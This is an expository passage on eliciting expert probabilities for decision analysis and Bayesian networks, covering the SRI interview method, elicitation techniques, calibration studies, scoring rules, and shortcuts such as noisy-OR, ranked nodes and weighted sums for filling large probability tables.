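MYCIN ran whether a certainty factor stood for a change in belief, the rule author's confidence or the danger of an organism. A probability has one meaning, so the elicitor has to make sure that the expert's answer has that meaning. The best-known procedure comes from the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Spetzler and Staël von Holstein presented it at a conference in 1972 and later published it in a journal as *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975). *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) added sample questions and a simulated interview. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who were then studying the errors people make in judging probabilities, advised the group.

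An SRI interview usually lasts 30 to 90 minutes and covers one uncertain quantity. In about half of cases, the preparation takes longer than the probability questions. Because the interviews take a lot of an expert's time, the analysts reserve them for quantities that could change the decision.

The manual's sample interview follows a real one closely, with the names and numbers disguised. Ed Smallcastle, who works in marketing, has to judge how many units of a new machine called THETA his company would sell in a year once the market has matured.

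### Before any number

The elicitor begins by explaining what the answers are for and finding out what the expert stands to gain or lose by them. Smallcastle says that as a salesman he beat his own estimate by 400% every year, and agrees that he tends to forecast low to have a good chance of success. He also wants management to approve THETA. Other experts hide their uncertainty because they think someone in their position ought to know the answer. In the SRI method, the elicitor discusses these pressures openly and points out that a probability, unlike a sales target, is not a commitment. When Smallcastle still won't consider a low figure, the elicitor asks him to imagine that he has moved to another part of the company and can only watch.

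Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, reports that experts are often less willing to give probabilities because they suspect that someone will check their numbers against a correct figure. She advises telling them that the elicitor wants their own judgement and that they can revise it later.

Next, the elicitor and the expert define the event or quantity. The SRI group's test is whether a clairvoyant, who knows the future but can't read minds, could give the value without asking any questions. "The price of wheat in 1974" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask what kind of wheat, on which day and at which exchange. The closing price of durum wheat on a named day at a named exchange passes. In medicine, "the patient has trouble swallowing" fails, but "the patient can swallow only liquids at the first examination" comes much closer to passing.

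The expert chooses the unit, since someone in the oil business may think in gallons, barrels or tank cars. Stael von Holstein and Matheson warn that a scale marked in millions usually produces an underestimate if the true value is in the billions. The definition should also state what the expert takes for granted. Smallcastle, for example, counted only sales to accounting departments and left out other uses such as inventory control. Experts also often leave out strikes, wars and price controls because they don't feel responsible for predicting them. Once the elicitor has written these assumptions down, someone else can supply their probabilities.

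The elicitor then asks what evidence the expert is using. A common mistake is to give too much weight to the latest piece. One company expected high demand for a new product, test-marketed it with slightly unfavourable results, and concluded that demand would be low, even though such tests had been poor predictors in the past. To avoid this mistake, the elicitor asks separately for the probability of each level of demand before the test and the probability of the test result at each level, then combines them using Bayes' theorem. When the evidence is less distinct, the elicitor asks how similar cases turned out. Smallcastle says that sales of comparable products beat the forecast about half the time, and that they ranged from a tenth to four times the forecast.

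Another mistake is anchoring, which means starting from a convenient figure and adjusting it too little. Smallcastle's estimate for THETA is 1,000 units, the figure in the company's plans. The elicitor asks Smallcastle to suppose that four years have passed and sales have reached 2,000, and to explain how that happened. The elicitor then asks for a story in which sales fall below 500. People find it fairly easy to explain an outcome once told it has occurred, and explaining it brings out possibilities they had not considered.

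### Ways of getting the number

There are several ways to ask for the probability itself. The example in the table, adapted from Renooij, is a patient with a long tumour of the oesophagus (the tube from throat to stomach) who may be able to swallow only liquids.

| Method | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Direct estimate | What is the probability that this patient can swallow only liquids? |
| Marked scale | Please put a cross on this line between 0 and 100 to show how likely that is. |
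| Probability wheel | Would you rather bet that this patient can swallow only liquids, or that the pointer will stop on orange? |
| Reference lottery | Would you rather win a holiday if this patient can swallow only liquids, or have a 40% chance of the same holiday? |
| Natural frequencies | Think of 100 patients like this one. How many can swallow only liquids? |
| Quantiles | For what length would you say that the tumour is as likely to be longer as shorter? |
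| Hypothetical samples | You said 40%. If you now saw 20 more such patients, and 14 could swallow only liquids, what would you say? |

Asking directly for a probability is the quickest method. The SRI group found that most people have difficulty giving one, and that many who prefer this method later have little confidence in their first answers. Wording matters for small probabilities, because people can tell "1 in 100" from "1 in 1,000" more easily than 0.01 from 0.001.

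With a marked scale, the expert puts a cross on a line and the elicitor measures its position, so the expert doesn't have to write a number that looks more exact than their judgement. The method is almost as fast as a direct estimate, and a version with words beside the numbers was built for networks that need thousands of answers. But people tend to favour the middle of the line, or to space their crosses evenly if several share one line. An ordinary scale also has no room for very small probabilities.

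The probability wheel is a disk with a fixed pointer and two sectors, orange and blue, whose sizes the elicitor can change. The expert chooses between betting on the event and betting that the pointer will land on orange. The elicitor first makes the orange sector obviously too small, then obviously too large, so the first two choices are easy, and then narrows the gap until the expert doesn't mind which bet to take. If that happens when 40% of the disk is orange, the expert's probability is 0.4. The expert never has to state a number, and can see the chances of the event and its opposite together. The wheel works only for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, because smaller sectors are hard to tell apart. Renooij also notes that experts may realise they are just estimating how much of the disk is orange, which makes the method little different from asking for a number directly.

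A reference lottery works in the same way, with a stated chance in place of the disk. The two lotteries must offer the same prizes so that the expert's attitude to risk cancels out. In an older version, the expert chooses between a sure sum of money x and a gamble that pays $10,000 if the event happens and $1 if it doesn't. If the expert is indifferent, the elicitor assumes that x = 10,000p + (1 − p) and solves for p. An expert who believes the probability is 0.3 but dislikes risk might be indifferent at $2,000, and the formula would then give 0.2. Doctors may still dislike a reference lottery that asks them to imagine winning a holiday because a patient does badly.

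For rare events, the elicitor can offer a known chance for comparison, such as tossing ten heads in a row (about 1 in 1,000). The SRI manual also suggests a royal flush in poker, which it puts at roughly 1 in 65,000. The true figure for five cards is about 1 in 650,000, so even specialists can be off by a factor of ten. The SRI group prefers to break a rare event into more likely steps. If an accident requires three failures, with probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50 given the ones before, its probability is 1 in 100,000, and the expert only has to judge events within ordinary experience.

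Experts can give a natural frequency, which is a count of cases, instead of a probability. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that people handle counts better than probabilities, and found that the share of students who solved problems with Bayes' theorem rose from 16% to 46% when they received the information as counts. Counts also help people avoid a well-known error. Given a description of Linda, a woman who sounds like a political activist, most people say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. When asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, most give the smaller number for feminist bank tellers. But when Renooij worked with two cancer specialists, they often could not imagine 100 patients with the same combination of features, because oesophageal cancer is rare in the Netherlands.

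Quantiles are for quantities that can take many values, such as length or sales. The elicitor finds the median, the value the expert thinks the quantity is equally likely to be above or below, and then splits each half in the same way to find the quartiles. The SRI group stop there, because each answer depends on the previous ones and errors accumulate. They also save this method for late in the interview, because an early median becomes an anchor. Smallcastle gives a median of 1,200 and quartiles of 1,000 and 1,400, so he puts a 25% chance on sales below 1,000. When the elicitor asks again with the wheel, his answer implies 35%.

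Hypothetical samples show how firmly the expert holds an opinion. Suppose the expert gives a probability of 0.4, then raises it to 0.5 after imagining 20 new patients, 14 of whom can swallow only liquids. If the first opinion carries as much weight as n patients, then (0.4n + 14) / (n + 20) = 0.5, which gives n = 40. The expert's experience therefore equals 40 recorded cases, and the model can use this figure when real data arrive. But in many experiments people revised their probabilities less than Bayes' theorem requires, and an expert who does so here will seem to know more than they do.

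### Checking the answers

The SRI elicitor plots each answer on a graph and keeps the graph out of sight so that the expert does not try to draw a smooth curve. Contradictions show up quickly, as when Smallcastle first gives a 10% chance that sales will exceed 3,000 and later a 5% chance that they will exceed 2,500. These answers are inconsistent because any sales above 3,000 are also above 2,500. When the elicitor points this out, Smallcastle lowers the first figure to less than 5%.

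An odd shape can also be useful. In another of the manual's examples, an expert judges how many tanks of a certain type a country will have in five years. The answers imply a probability of 0.27 for 400 to 600 tanks, 0.17 for 600 to 1,000, and 0.31 for 1,000 to 1,200. The expert may decide that the two peaks make no sense and start again, or there may be a good reason for them, for instance if the number depends on whether the tank works only in the desert or also in the tropics. In that case it is easier to ask about each situation separately.

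Finally, the elicitor uses the curve to make up pairs of bets that the expert should find equally attractive. If the expert finds it hard to choose between the bets in three to five pairs, the interview can end. For a single event, Renooij recommends also asking for the probability that the event does not happen, and checking that the two add up to one.

### Asking from cause to effect

Physicians prefer to judge how often a disease produces a finding, rather than how likely the disease is given the finding, partly because they learned from textbooks that describe diseases one at a time. The second question is also harder, because they have to combine several judgements in their head.

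Doctors often misjudge the probability of a disease given a finding. In 1982 the physician David Eddy described asking doctors about a woman with a 1% chance of breast cancer and a positive X-ray. The X-ray detects 79.2% of cancers and is wrongly positive in 9.6% of women without cancer. About 95 in 100 doctors put her chance of cancer at around 75%. The correct answer is 0.00792 / (0.00792 + 0.09504), or about 8%. The doctors had apparently confused the probability of the disease given the finding, which Eddy asked for, with the probability of the finding given the disease. An elicitor can avoid this mistake by asking only for the probability of the finding and having the computer calculate the probability of the disease.

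People also make errors when they judge from cause to effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 165 people which was more probable, that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations, and 75 people said they were equal. Of the rest, 69 chose the first and 21 the second. People seem to think that a cause is better evidence for its effect than the effect is for the cause, so an expert may overstate how often a disease produces its typical signs.

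Experts do not always find it easiest to give probabilities from cause to effect. Monti and Carenini, in *Dealing with the Expert Inconsistency in Probability Elicitation* (2000), describe a network for chronic headaches in which some links are only correlations, and the builders pointed those arrows whichever way made the probabilities easier to elicit. Their expert had earlier worked on INTERNIST, which uses evoking strengths to rate how strongly a finding should suggest a disease. After years of making such judgments, a specialist may find it natural to reason from finding to disease.

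### How good the answers are

An expert is well calibrated if events they give a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for their other probabilities. An expert can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

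Most laboratory studies ask general-knowledge questions. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, for example, asks people whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, and how probable it is that their answer is correct. Researchers then compare the stated probabilities with the share of correct answers (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). They usually find that people are overconfident. In experiments published in 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people who gave odds of a million to one were wrong several times in every hundred. People also give ranges for quantities that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students for ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time, but the truth fell outside them in more than a third of cases.

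People also judge an event more probable if examples come to mind easily, which Tversky and Kahneman called availability. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how often Americans died from 41 causes. Respondents judged homicide about as common as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people but was in the news far less. In the same research, estimates depended on the figure people were given first, an effect called anchoring. Those told that about 50,000 Americans a year died in car accidents gave higher figures for other causes than those told that 1,000 died from electrocution.

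Renooij reports three arguments by the psychologist Ward Edwards that results from students answering quiz questions may not carry over to experts judging their own field: experts know the subject, they can learn to judge probabilities, and the elicitor can check their answers for consistency. Studies of weather forecasters support this view. In *Calibration of Probabilities* (1981), a review of the research up to 1980, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips describe these forecasters as "quite well calibrated". In about 25,000 rain forecasts by Chicago forecasters over four years, the share of times it rained stayed close to the stated probability.

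Doctors do much worse. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead had nine physicians judge the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough. Among patients given a probability of nearly 0.9, fewer than one in five had pneumonia. More information doesn't necessarily help. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and students a case history in four instalments and asked the same 25 questions after each. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%.

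The forecasters have the advantage of answering the same question every day and finding out the next day whether they were right, while a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient sent home with a cough. Missing a case of pneumonia is also worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so the doctors may have given some of their high numbers out of caution as well as belief. That is a reason to ask about probabilities and consequences separately, although stated preferences have biases too.

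### What feedback and training change

When Alpert and Raiffa told their students how they had done and tested them again, the share of true values outside the 98% ranges fell sharply, to about 20%, but this was still about ten times the expected 2%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants were already using probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

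This suggests that an elicitor should give an expert a short practice session with feedback, using questions as close as possible to the real ones. Renooij recommends including questions from the expert's own field, but this is difficult for the many network variables whose true values nobody can observe.

A simpler technique, which needs no feedback, is to have people write down reasons why their chosen answer might be wrong. Koriat and colleagues found that doing so improved people's calibration, while writing down reasons in the answer's favour made no difference. The SRI elicitor's requests for stories about extreme outcomes probably help in a similar way, by making the expert think of evidence against the first estimate.

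An analyst could also correct the numbers without training anyone. If events that an expert rates at 0.20 happen 35% of the time, the model could use 0.35. Stael von Holstein and Matheson almost always prefer training, because experts object when someone else changes their judgements. The expert's past record may also be out of date or come from a different kind of question.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, question whether calibration is the right target. They show that a person who learns each outcome before making the next judgement should expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, a person should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. For example, a sales manager may forecast sales of 50 products without knowing whether a recession is coming. If one comes, most of the forecasts will be too high, even if each was reasonable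 at the time. Kadane and Lichtenstein therefore suspect that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced, though they don't think this explains away the overconfidence that earlier studies found.

### Rewarding honest answers

A scoring rule gives the expert a reward or penalty that depends on the stated probability and on what happens. It is proper if experts do best on average by stating what they really believe. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, takes its name from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. If the expert states r, the penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. An expert who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of

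p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on r, and the first is smallest only when r = p, so the expert minimizes the expected penalty by reporting p. Another rule that looks just as reasonable can encourage experts to misreport their beliefs. If the penalty is 1 − r when the event happens and r when it doesn't, the expected penalty is p + r(1 − 2p), so an expert who believes the probability is 0.7 does best to report 1.

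The Brier score gives experts only a weak incentive to report their exact beliefs. An expert who believes 0.7 but says 0.6 adds an average of 0.01 to a penalty that can be as high as 1. Saying 0.01 when the true belief is 0.001 adds about 0.00008, so the score hardly discourages a tenfold error in the small probabilities that medical models need. A logarithmic score punishes such errors more heavily, but its penalty is infinite if the expert says 0 and the event happens.

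Scoring also requires someone to find out what happened, which is easy for tomorrow's rain but impractical for a disease that doctors can't confirm or an accident expected once in 10,000 years. If the reward is money, experts who dislike risk can also gain by moving their answers towards 0.5. Stael von Holstein and Matheson doubt that scoring rules prevent much deliberate distortion, because an expert's employer usually offers much stronger incentives. A small prize for accuracy would not have outweighed Smallcastle's interest in getting THETA approved. Scores are still useful for comparing experts after the event, although a bad score does not show whether the expert was ignorant, dishonest or poorly calibrated.

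### Comparing the methods

It is hard to test which method records an expert's beliefs most accurately, because nobody can observe the beliefs directly. In *A Method for Evaluating Elicitation Schemes for Probabilities* (2001), Wang, Dash and Druzdzel dealt with this by creating the experience on which the beliefs were based. They had 28 graduate students play a computer game for 30 minutes in which a cat chases a mouse. The cat's direction depended on which mouse was present, where it was, the cat's mood and which button the player pressed, with probabilities the players didn't know. The program recorded everything each player saw, usually 400 to 800 moves. Each player then estimated the probabilities of the cat's movements by typing numbers, using a probability wheel and adjusting a bar with a scale.

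The researchers compared these estimates with the frequencies in each player's own record, so players were not penalized for having seen an unusual run of moves. The bar was more accurate (p = 0.03) and faster (p = 0.007) than typed numbers. The wheel was slightly more accurate than typed numbers (p = 0.07) but no faster, and its accuracy did not clearly differ from the bar's. These are one-sided tests on a small group, so the advantage in accuracy is not firmly established. The players also judged 32 combinations of circumstances after seeing each only 12 to 25 times on average, which is very different from a specialist's years of practice.

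Monti and Carenini compared methods with a specialist and found that his answers changed with the way they asked. For the first version of their headache network, he chose among six ranges running from impossible to certain. They later asked him again for 24 probabilities that could affect the diagnosis, this time using bets and lotteries. He preferred the lotteries because the bets made him work out sums of money in his head. Several of the new answers fell outside the ranges he had chosen before.

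Monti and Carenini also tried a method that avoids absolute numbers. The expert compared findings in pairs, saying how many times more likely one was than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. Twelve findings make 66 pairs for each of the two types of headache, but the comparisons took about as long as the 24 direct questions. The extra comparisons make it possible to check consistency. If A is twice as likely as B, and B twice as likely as C, then A should be four times as likely as C, and a standard index measures how far the answers depart from this. The expert's scores were 0.05 and 0.06, within the usual limit of 0.10, but the individual comparisons contained obvious contradictions, and they concluded that the limit was too lax for probabilities. The comparisons also yield only relative likelihoods, so for findings that can occur together the elicitor still needs at least one absolute probability.

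When Monti and Carenini showed the expert where his ranges and lottery answers disagreed, he could not say which he trusted more. He settled each conflict by taking the midpoint between the lottery answer and the nearest end of the range. He had warned from the start that it was hard to give sensible numbers for headaches and that more questions might not improve them. They recommend pointing out contradictions as soon as they arise, while the expert still remembers the reasons for each answer.

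Renooij found that no method was consistently best in earlier comparisons, and that the methods had not been systematically tested for Bayesian networks. She also cites doubts about whether slow methods such as lotteries are more accurate than quick ones such as scales. Slow methods are hardly practical for a large network. At three minutes each, eliciting the 14,000 probabilities in Pathfinder would take 700 hours.

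## Filling large probability tables

An elicitor can reduce those 700 hours by getting each answer faster, or by asking for fewer answers and calculating the rest of the table from them. A team in the Netherlands first worked on getting answers faster, after a long struggle with the standard methods.

### Asking faster: the oesophagus network

The Antoni van Leeuwenhoekhuis, a Dutch cancer hospital, treated about a hundred patients a year for oesophageal cancer. In the 1990s its doctors chose treatments by a standard protocol based on only a few variables, and 80% of patients responded well. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (1999), van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues describe an attempt to improve on the protocol with an influence diagram for choosing each patient's treatment individually. They worked out its structure with two cancer specialists over about two years, in two-hour interviews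 held every two or three weeks. The diagram had one decision and more than 70 uncertain variables, and it needed almost 3,000 probabilities.

The disease is rare in the Netherlands, so the hospital had too few good records to estimate these probabilities, and the team set the records aside for testing. A thorough search of the medical literature produced hardly any usable numbers. The team therefore had to rely on the two specialists, who had little or no experience expressing their knowledge as numbers.

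The team experimented with the standard methods on and off for more than a year without success. When marking probabilities on a scale, the specialists struggled with the mathematical notation, found that the line gave them little guidance, and tended to space their marks neatly. Frequencies did not help, because the specialists could not picture a hundred similar patients. Lotteries took too long to use thousands of times.

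The method that finally worked uses a separate question, in plain words, for each probability. For example, the elicitor describes a patient with a polypoid tumour (one that bulges from the wall) less than 5 cm long and asks the specialist how likely it is that the tumour has grown into the muscle layer but no further. The specialist answers by marking a point on a vertical scale beside the question, labelled with both numbers and words.

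The words came from four studies. People in the first study listed the expressions of probability they commonly used, and the team kept the seven most frequent. A second group ranked these in a fairly stable order. A third judged how close in meaning each pair was, and from these judgements the team calculated a position for each expression:

| Expression (translated from Dutch) | certain | probable | expected | fifty-fifty | uncertain | improbable | impossible |
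|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the scale | 100% | 85% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 15% | 0% |

In the fourth study, people made the same decisions whether they received probabilities as words or numbers. The team placed the words near the numbers but not level with them, so that experts would use the words as a separate guide rather than as translations of the numbers. They also softened the labels at the two ends of the scale to "(almost) certain" and "(almost) impossible".

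The elicitors grouped the questions by distribution, so the specialists did not have to picture a new kind of patient for each one. They advised the specialists to assign the easiest probabilities first and then divide the remaining probability among the other values.

The specialists now gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. In two months, with a two-hour interview every two weeks, they completed the part of the diagram that covers the tumour's characteristics, depth and spread, which has 40 variables and about a thousand probabilities. The elicitors spent some ten hours preparing the questions for each interview, or 40 to 50 hours over four or five interviews. That is between two and three minutes of preparation per probability, so the total labour was still considerable, but the specialists no longer had to do most of it.

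The oncologists said afterwards that they thought in words when they were unsure and in numbers when they were on familiar ground. They read "improbable" as 5% or less, rather than 15%, because oncologists rarely tell patients that anything is impossible. This caused no misunderstanding because the scale also showed numbers. They would have liked another label at about 40%. Like other scales, this one has little room for probabilities very close to 0 or 1, but the oncologists never seemed to want such values.

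The scale was not the only reason for the speed. Van der Gaag and colleagues point out that the specialists had become used to numbers during the failed attempts. The elicitors had also told them that rough answers would do for now, because a sensitivity analysis would later show which ones were worth refining.

The interviews also produced a shortcut that reduced the number of questions. After giving the probabilities of the four depths of invasion, T1 (shallowest) to T4, for short polypoid tumours, the specialists said that patients with ulcerating tumours of the same length were 10% worse off. The team called such a statement a trend. They agreed with the specialists that it meant that 10% of the patients at each depth except the last would have been one level deeper. If x₁ to x₄ are the probabilities for polypoid tumours, those for ulcerating tumours are

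y₁ = 0.9x₁, y₂ = 0.9x₂ + 0.1x₁, y₃ = 0.9x₃ + 0.1x₂, y₄ = x₄ + 0.1x₃

Suppose the specialists had given 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polypoid tumour | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Patients who move one level deeper | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.02 | |
| Patients who arrive from the level before | | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Ulcerating tumour | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

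The new probabilities always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the expert gives one answer instead of three. The shortcut works if the same share of patients moves at every depth. If ulceration made shallow tumours much more dangerous but hardly affected deep ones, a single percentage would be wrong for both.

The team tested the finished part of the network on the records they had set aside. Of the 184 patients, 155 had one of six stages recorded. The team entered each patient's test results and compared the stage that the network made most probable with the recorded one. They matched in 94 cases, or 61%. The network did worst on the most advanced stage, IVB, where it favoured another stage for about 70% of patients, though IVB often came second. Excluding the IVB patients, it was right 68% of the time. Because the specialists had rounded most of their answers to the nearest 5%, the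 team also counted the network as correct if the recorded stage's probability was within 5% of the highest. This raised accuracy across all 155 patients to close to 70%.

Van der Gaag and colleagues call these results encouraging for rough first estimates. They warn that the records were biased, inconsistent and incomplete, and the test assumes that the recorded stages were right. The test also shows little about the elicitation method, because there were no numbers from slower methods to compare. Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues report in *Issues in the Probability Elicitation Process of Expert-Based Bayesian Networks* that a later version of the network had more than 4,000 probabilities and gave the correct stage for 85% of patients.

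### Causes that act separately: noisy-OR

Even fast elicitation takes too long when a table is very large. A finding with ten yes-or-no causes, the average number in QMR-BN, has a table of 1,024 rows, which would take five to seven hours to fill at the Dutch specialists' pace. The alternative is to ask experts for a few numbers and calculate the rest with a formula.

The best-known formula is noisy-OR, which Judea Pearl illustrated with a burglar alarm. Each possible cause has its own chance of setting off the alarm, and the alarm stays silent only if every cause that is present fails to set it off. If these failures are independent, then

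P(alarm | causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

where each p is the probability that one cause would set off the alarm by itself. Suppose a burglar would do so with probability 0.9, an earthquake with 0.3 and a power surge with 0.2. These three answers fill the whole table:

| Causes present | Calculation | P(alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 |
| Surge | | 0.20 |
| Earthquake | | 0.30 |
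| Burglar | | 0.90 |
| Earthquake and surge | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Burglar and surge | 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Burglar and earthquake | 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.93 |
| All three | 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.944 |

If the alarm sometimes goes off for no listed reason, the elicitor adds one more number, called the leak, for an extra cause that is treated as always present. With ten listed causes, the elicitor then asks for 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

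The questions are also easier, because the expert never has to imagine a burglary during an earthquake. Das points out in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* that people reason about burglaries and earthquakes separately, which is why the formula fits them.

Noisy-OR doesn't fit causes that affect each other. If two drugs each damage the liver in 1% of patients but together damage it in 30%, noisy-OR gives only 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%, for patients who take both. It also can't represent a parent that prevents the effect, because adding a cause never lowers the probability. Finally, each cause must have a state in which it has no influence. A burglar's absence is such a state, but an employee's skill has no natural equivalent.

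Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, regard the assumption as usually too strong for complex systems. They start from a general version of it, in which each parent xᵢ acts on the child through a hidden mechanism mᵢ of its own, and a fixed rule f combines the results:

P(y | x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ P(m₁ | x₁) × … × P(mₙ | xₙ)

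The sum runs over all combinations of mechanism values for which f gives y. If f makes the effect occur when at least one mechanism fires, the model is noisy-OR. If f returns the highest level that any mechanism produces, the model is noisy-MAX, which extends noisy-OR to effects with several degrees.

Drury and colleagues let several parents share a mechanism. The two drugs could form one group with its own small table (1% for each drug alone and 30% for both), while hepatitis could stay separate, with a probability of 0.5. For a patient with all three, the OR rule gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, whereas plain noisy-OR gives 0.51. Ten causes in five pairs would need 15 numbers, three per pair. But the expert also has to know which causes interact, and a wrong grouping brings back the original error.

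Builders can also add intermediate variables to the network. A child with four parents, each with three levels, needs a table of 81 rows. If two of the parents feed into one three-level summary variable and the other two into another, three tables of nine rows are enough, as long as the parents affect the child only through the summaries. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) deals with changing the graph for this purpose.

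### Ranked nodes

Many variables in business and engineering models have levels, such as low, medium and high, but no state that means "absent". Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and José Caballero designed the ranked nodes method for these variables in 2007. In *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks*, Laitila and Virtanen (2022) explain the method with a network in which how well a task goes depends on its difficulty and the employee's skill and concentration.

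The method gives each level a range on a scale from 0 to 1. With three levels, low covers the first third, medium the second and high the last. The expert gives each parent a weight and chooses a rule for combining the parents. The rule uses these weights to produce a point on the same scale for the child. The child's probabilities come from a bell curve centred on that point and cut off at 0 and 1. The expert also helps choose the variance, which sets the width of the curve.

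This example leaves out the difficulty of the task. An employee has high skill and low concentration, and the midpoints of these levels are 0.83 and 0.17. If skill has a weight of 0.6 and concentration 0.4, the weighted average is 0.57. A curve centered there with a variance of 0.04 gives a 12% chance of low success, 58% of medium and 30% of high. (The full method uses many points from each interval instead of the midpoint.) The same two weights and variance fill all nine rows.

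The weighted average is one of four rules. A weighted minimum pulls the result towards the weakest parent, which suits a task that a distracted employee will fail however skilled they are. A weighted maximum pulls it towards the strongest parent, and the fourth rule mixes the lowest and highest values. Combining the two midpoints with equal weights of 3 gives 0.33 under the weighted minimum and 0.67 under the weighted maximum, so the choice of rule can matter more than the exact weights.

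The method assumes that one such rule and one width describe the whole table. Laitila and Virtanen give two tests for this. First, if all the variables have the same number of levels and every parent is at the same level, that level must also be the child's most probable one. No choice of weights will work if the expert thinks that medium skill, concentration and difficulty most probably lead to anything other than medium success. Second, the child's two most probable levels must be next to each other, so the method cannot represent a gamble that usually ends very well or very badly. A builder can sometimes get round these limits by redefining the levels. Using different weights for different parts of the table can help where a single set doesn't fit.

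Until recently, elicitors had little guidance on finding the weights and often used trial and error. Laitila and Virtanen ask the expert to name the child's two most probable levels in a few extreme cases, where one parent is at its lowest level and the rest are at their highest, or the reverse. With three parents there are six such cases. A program then works out which rules and weights are consistent with the answers, and the expert picks values from among them.

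### Weighted sums

Das worried instead that many rows of a table describe situations an expert can't imagine. His example is a network that rates the efficiency of a small company from staff morale, staff training and managers' competence, each with five levels. One of the 125 rows describes a company with very high morale, very little training and incompetent managers. Experts have rarely seen such a company and would struggle to imagine how it would fare.

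Das therefore asks only about typical combinations. For each level of each parent, the expert says which levels of the other parents usually go with it, and gives the child's distribution for that case. The expert also gives each parent a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability for any row is then a weighted average:

P(child | y₁, …, yₙ) = w₁ × P(child | typical case with y₁) + … + wₙ × P(child | typical case with yₙ)

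The company example needs at most 15 distributions. If the expert thinks that low morale goes with low training and low competence, and likewise for the other levels, the number drops to five. The table shows two of these five, along with the distribution the formula gives for a company with high morale but low training and competence.

| Case | Very low | Low | Average | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
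| All three factors very low (from the expert) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| All three very high (from the expert) | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Only morale very high, morale weight 0.5 | 0.4025 | 0.0825 | 0.03 | 0.0825 | 0.4025 |
| Only morale very high, morale weight 0.1 | 0.7205 | 0.1365 | 0.03 | 0.0285 | 0.0845 |

With a morale weight of 0.5, a company with good morale and bad management is equally likely to be very efficient or very inefficient, and almost certainly not average. Das thinks this represents confusing evidence fairly, but an expert might well expect such a company to be average. Ranked nodes with the same weights would centre the curve at 0.5, making "average" the most probable level. Only the expert can say which result is closer to what they believe.

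The weighted sum requires the expert to see the parents as a related set, with typical combinations and comparable influence. It is a poor choice for the burglar alarm, because no particular level of earthquake goes with a burglary. The result always lies between the distributions the expert gave, so the method fails if an unusual combination has an effect more extreme than any typical one. Data for such tables rarely exist, so Das did not test the formula against data. He argued that it imitates how an expert would adjust the typical cases to fit an unusual one.

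The elicitor can also use experimental design to choose which rows to ask about. Alkhairy and Low-Choy did this in *Designing elicitation of expert knowledge into conditional probability tables in Bayesian networks* for a program that predicts where species live. The program has four settings with three options each, which makes 81 combinations. They asked about nine, chosen so that each pair of options from different settings appeared once, and fitted a regression to predict the rest.

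For comparison, the study used an older design that changes one setting at a time from the best case. Both designs reproduced most of the expert's 17 answers, about 14 and 13 respectively, so neither was clearly better on this measure, but the nine-row design gave less uncertain estimates of each setting's effect. The regression gives each setting a separate effect and has no interaction terms. It has nine coefficients, so nine answers are too few to test whether the settings interact.

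### Using whatever the expert will say

Experts who are reluctant to give numbers may still say confidently that one thing is more likely than another. In *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, Druzdzel and van der Gaag (1995) turn such statements into equations and inequalities. The four yes-or-no variables in their example are sharing needles, sexual intercourse, using a condom and HIV infection, which have 16 combinations, each with an unknown probability. The statement that 0.5% of the population is infected means that eight of the unknowns add up to 0.005. The statement that sharing needles makes infection more likely gives four inequalities, one for each combination of the other two variables.

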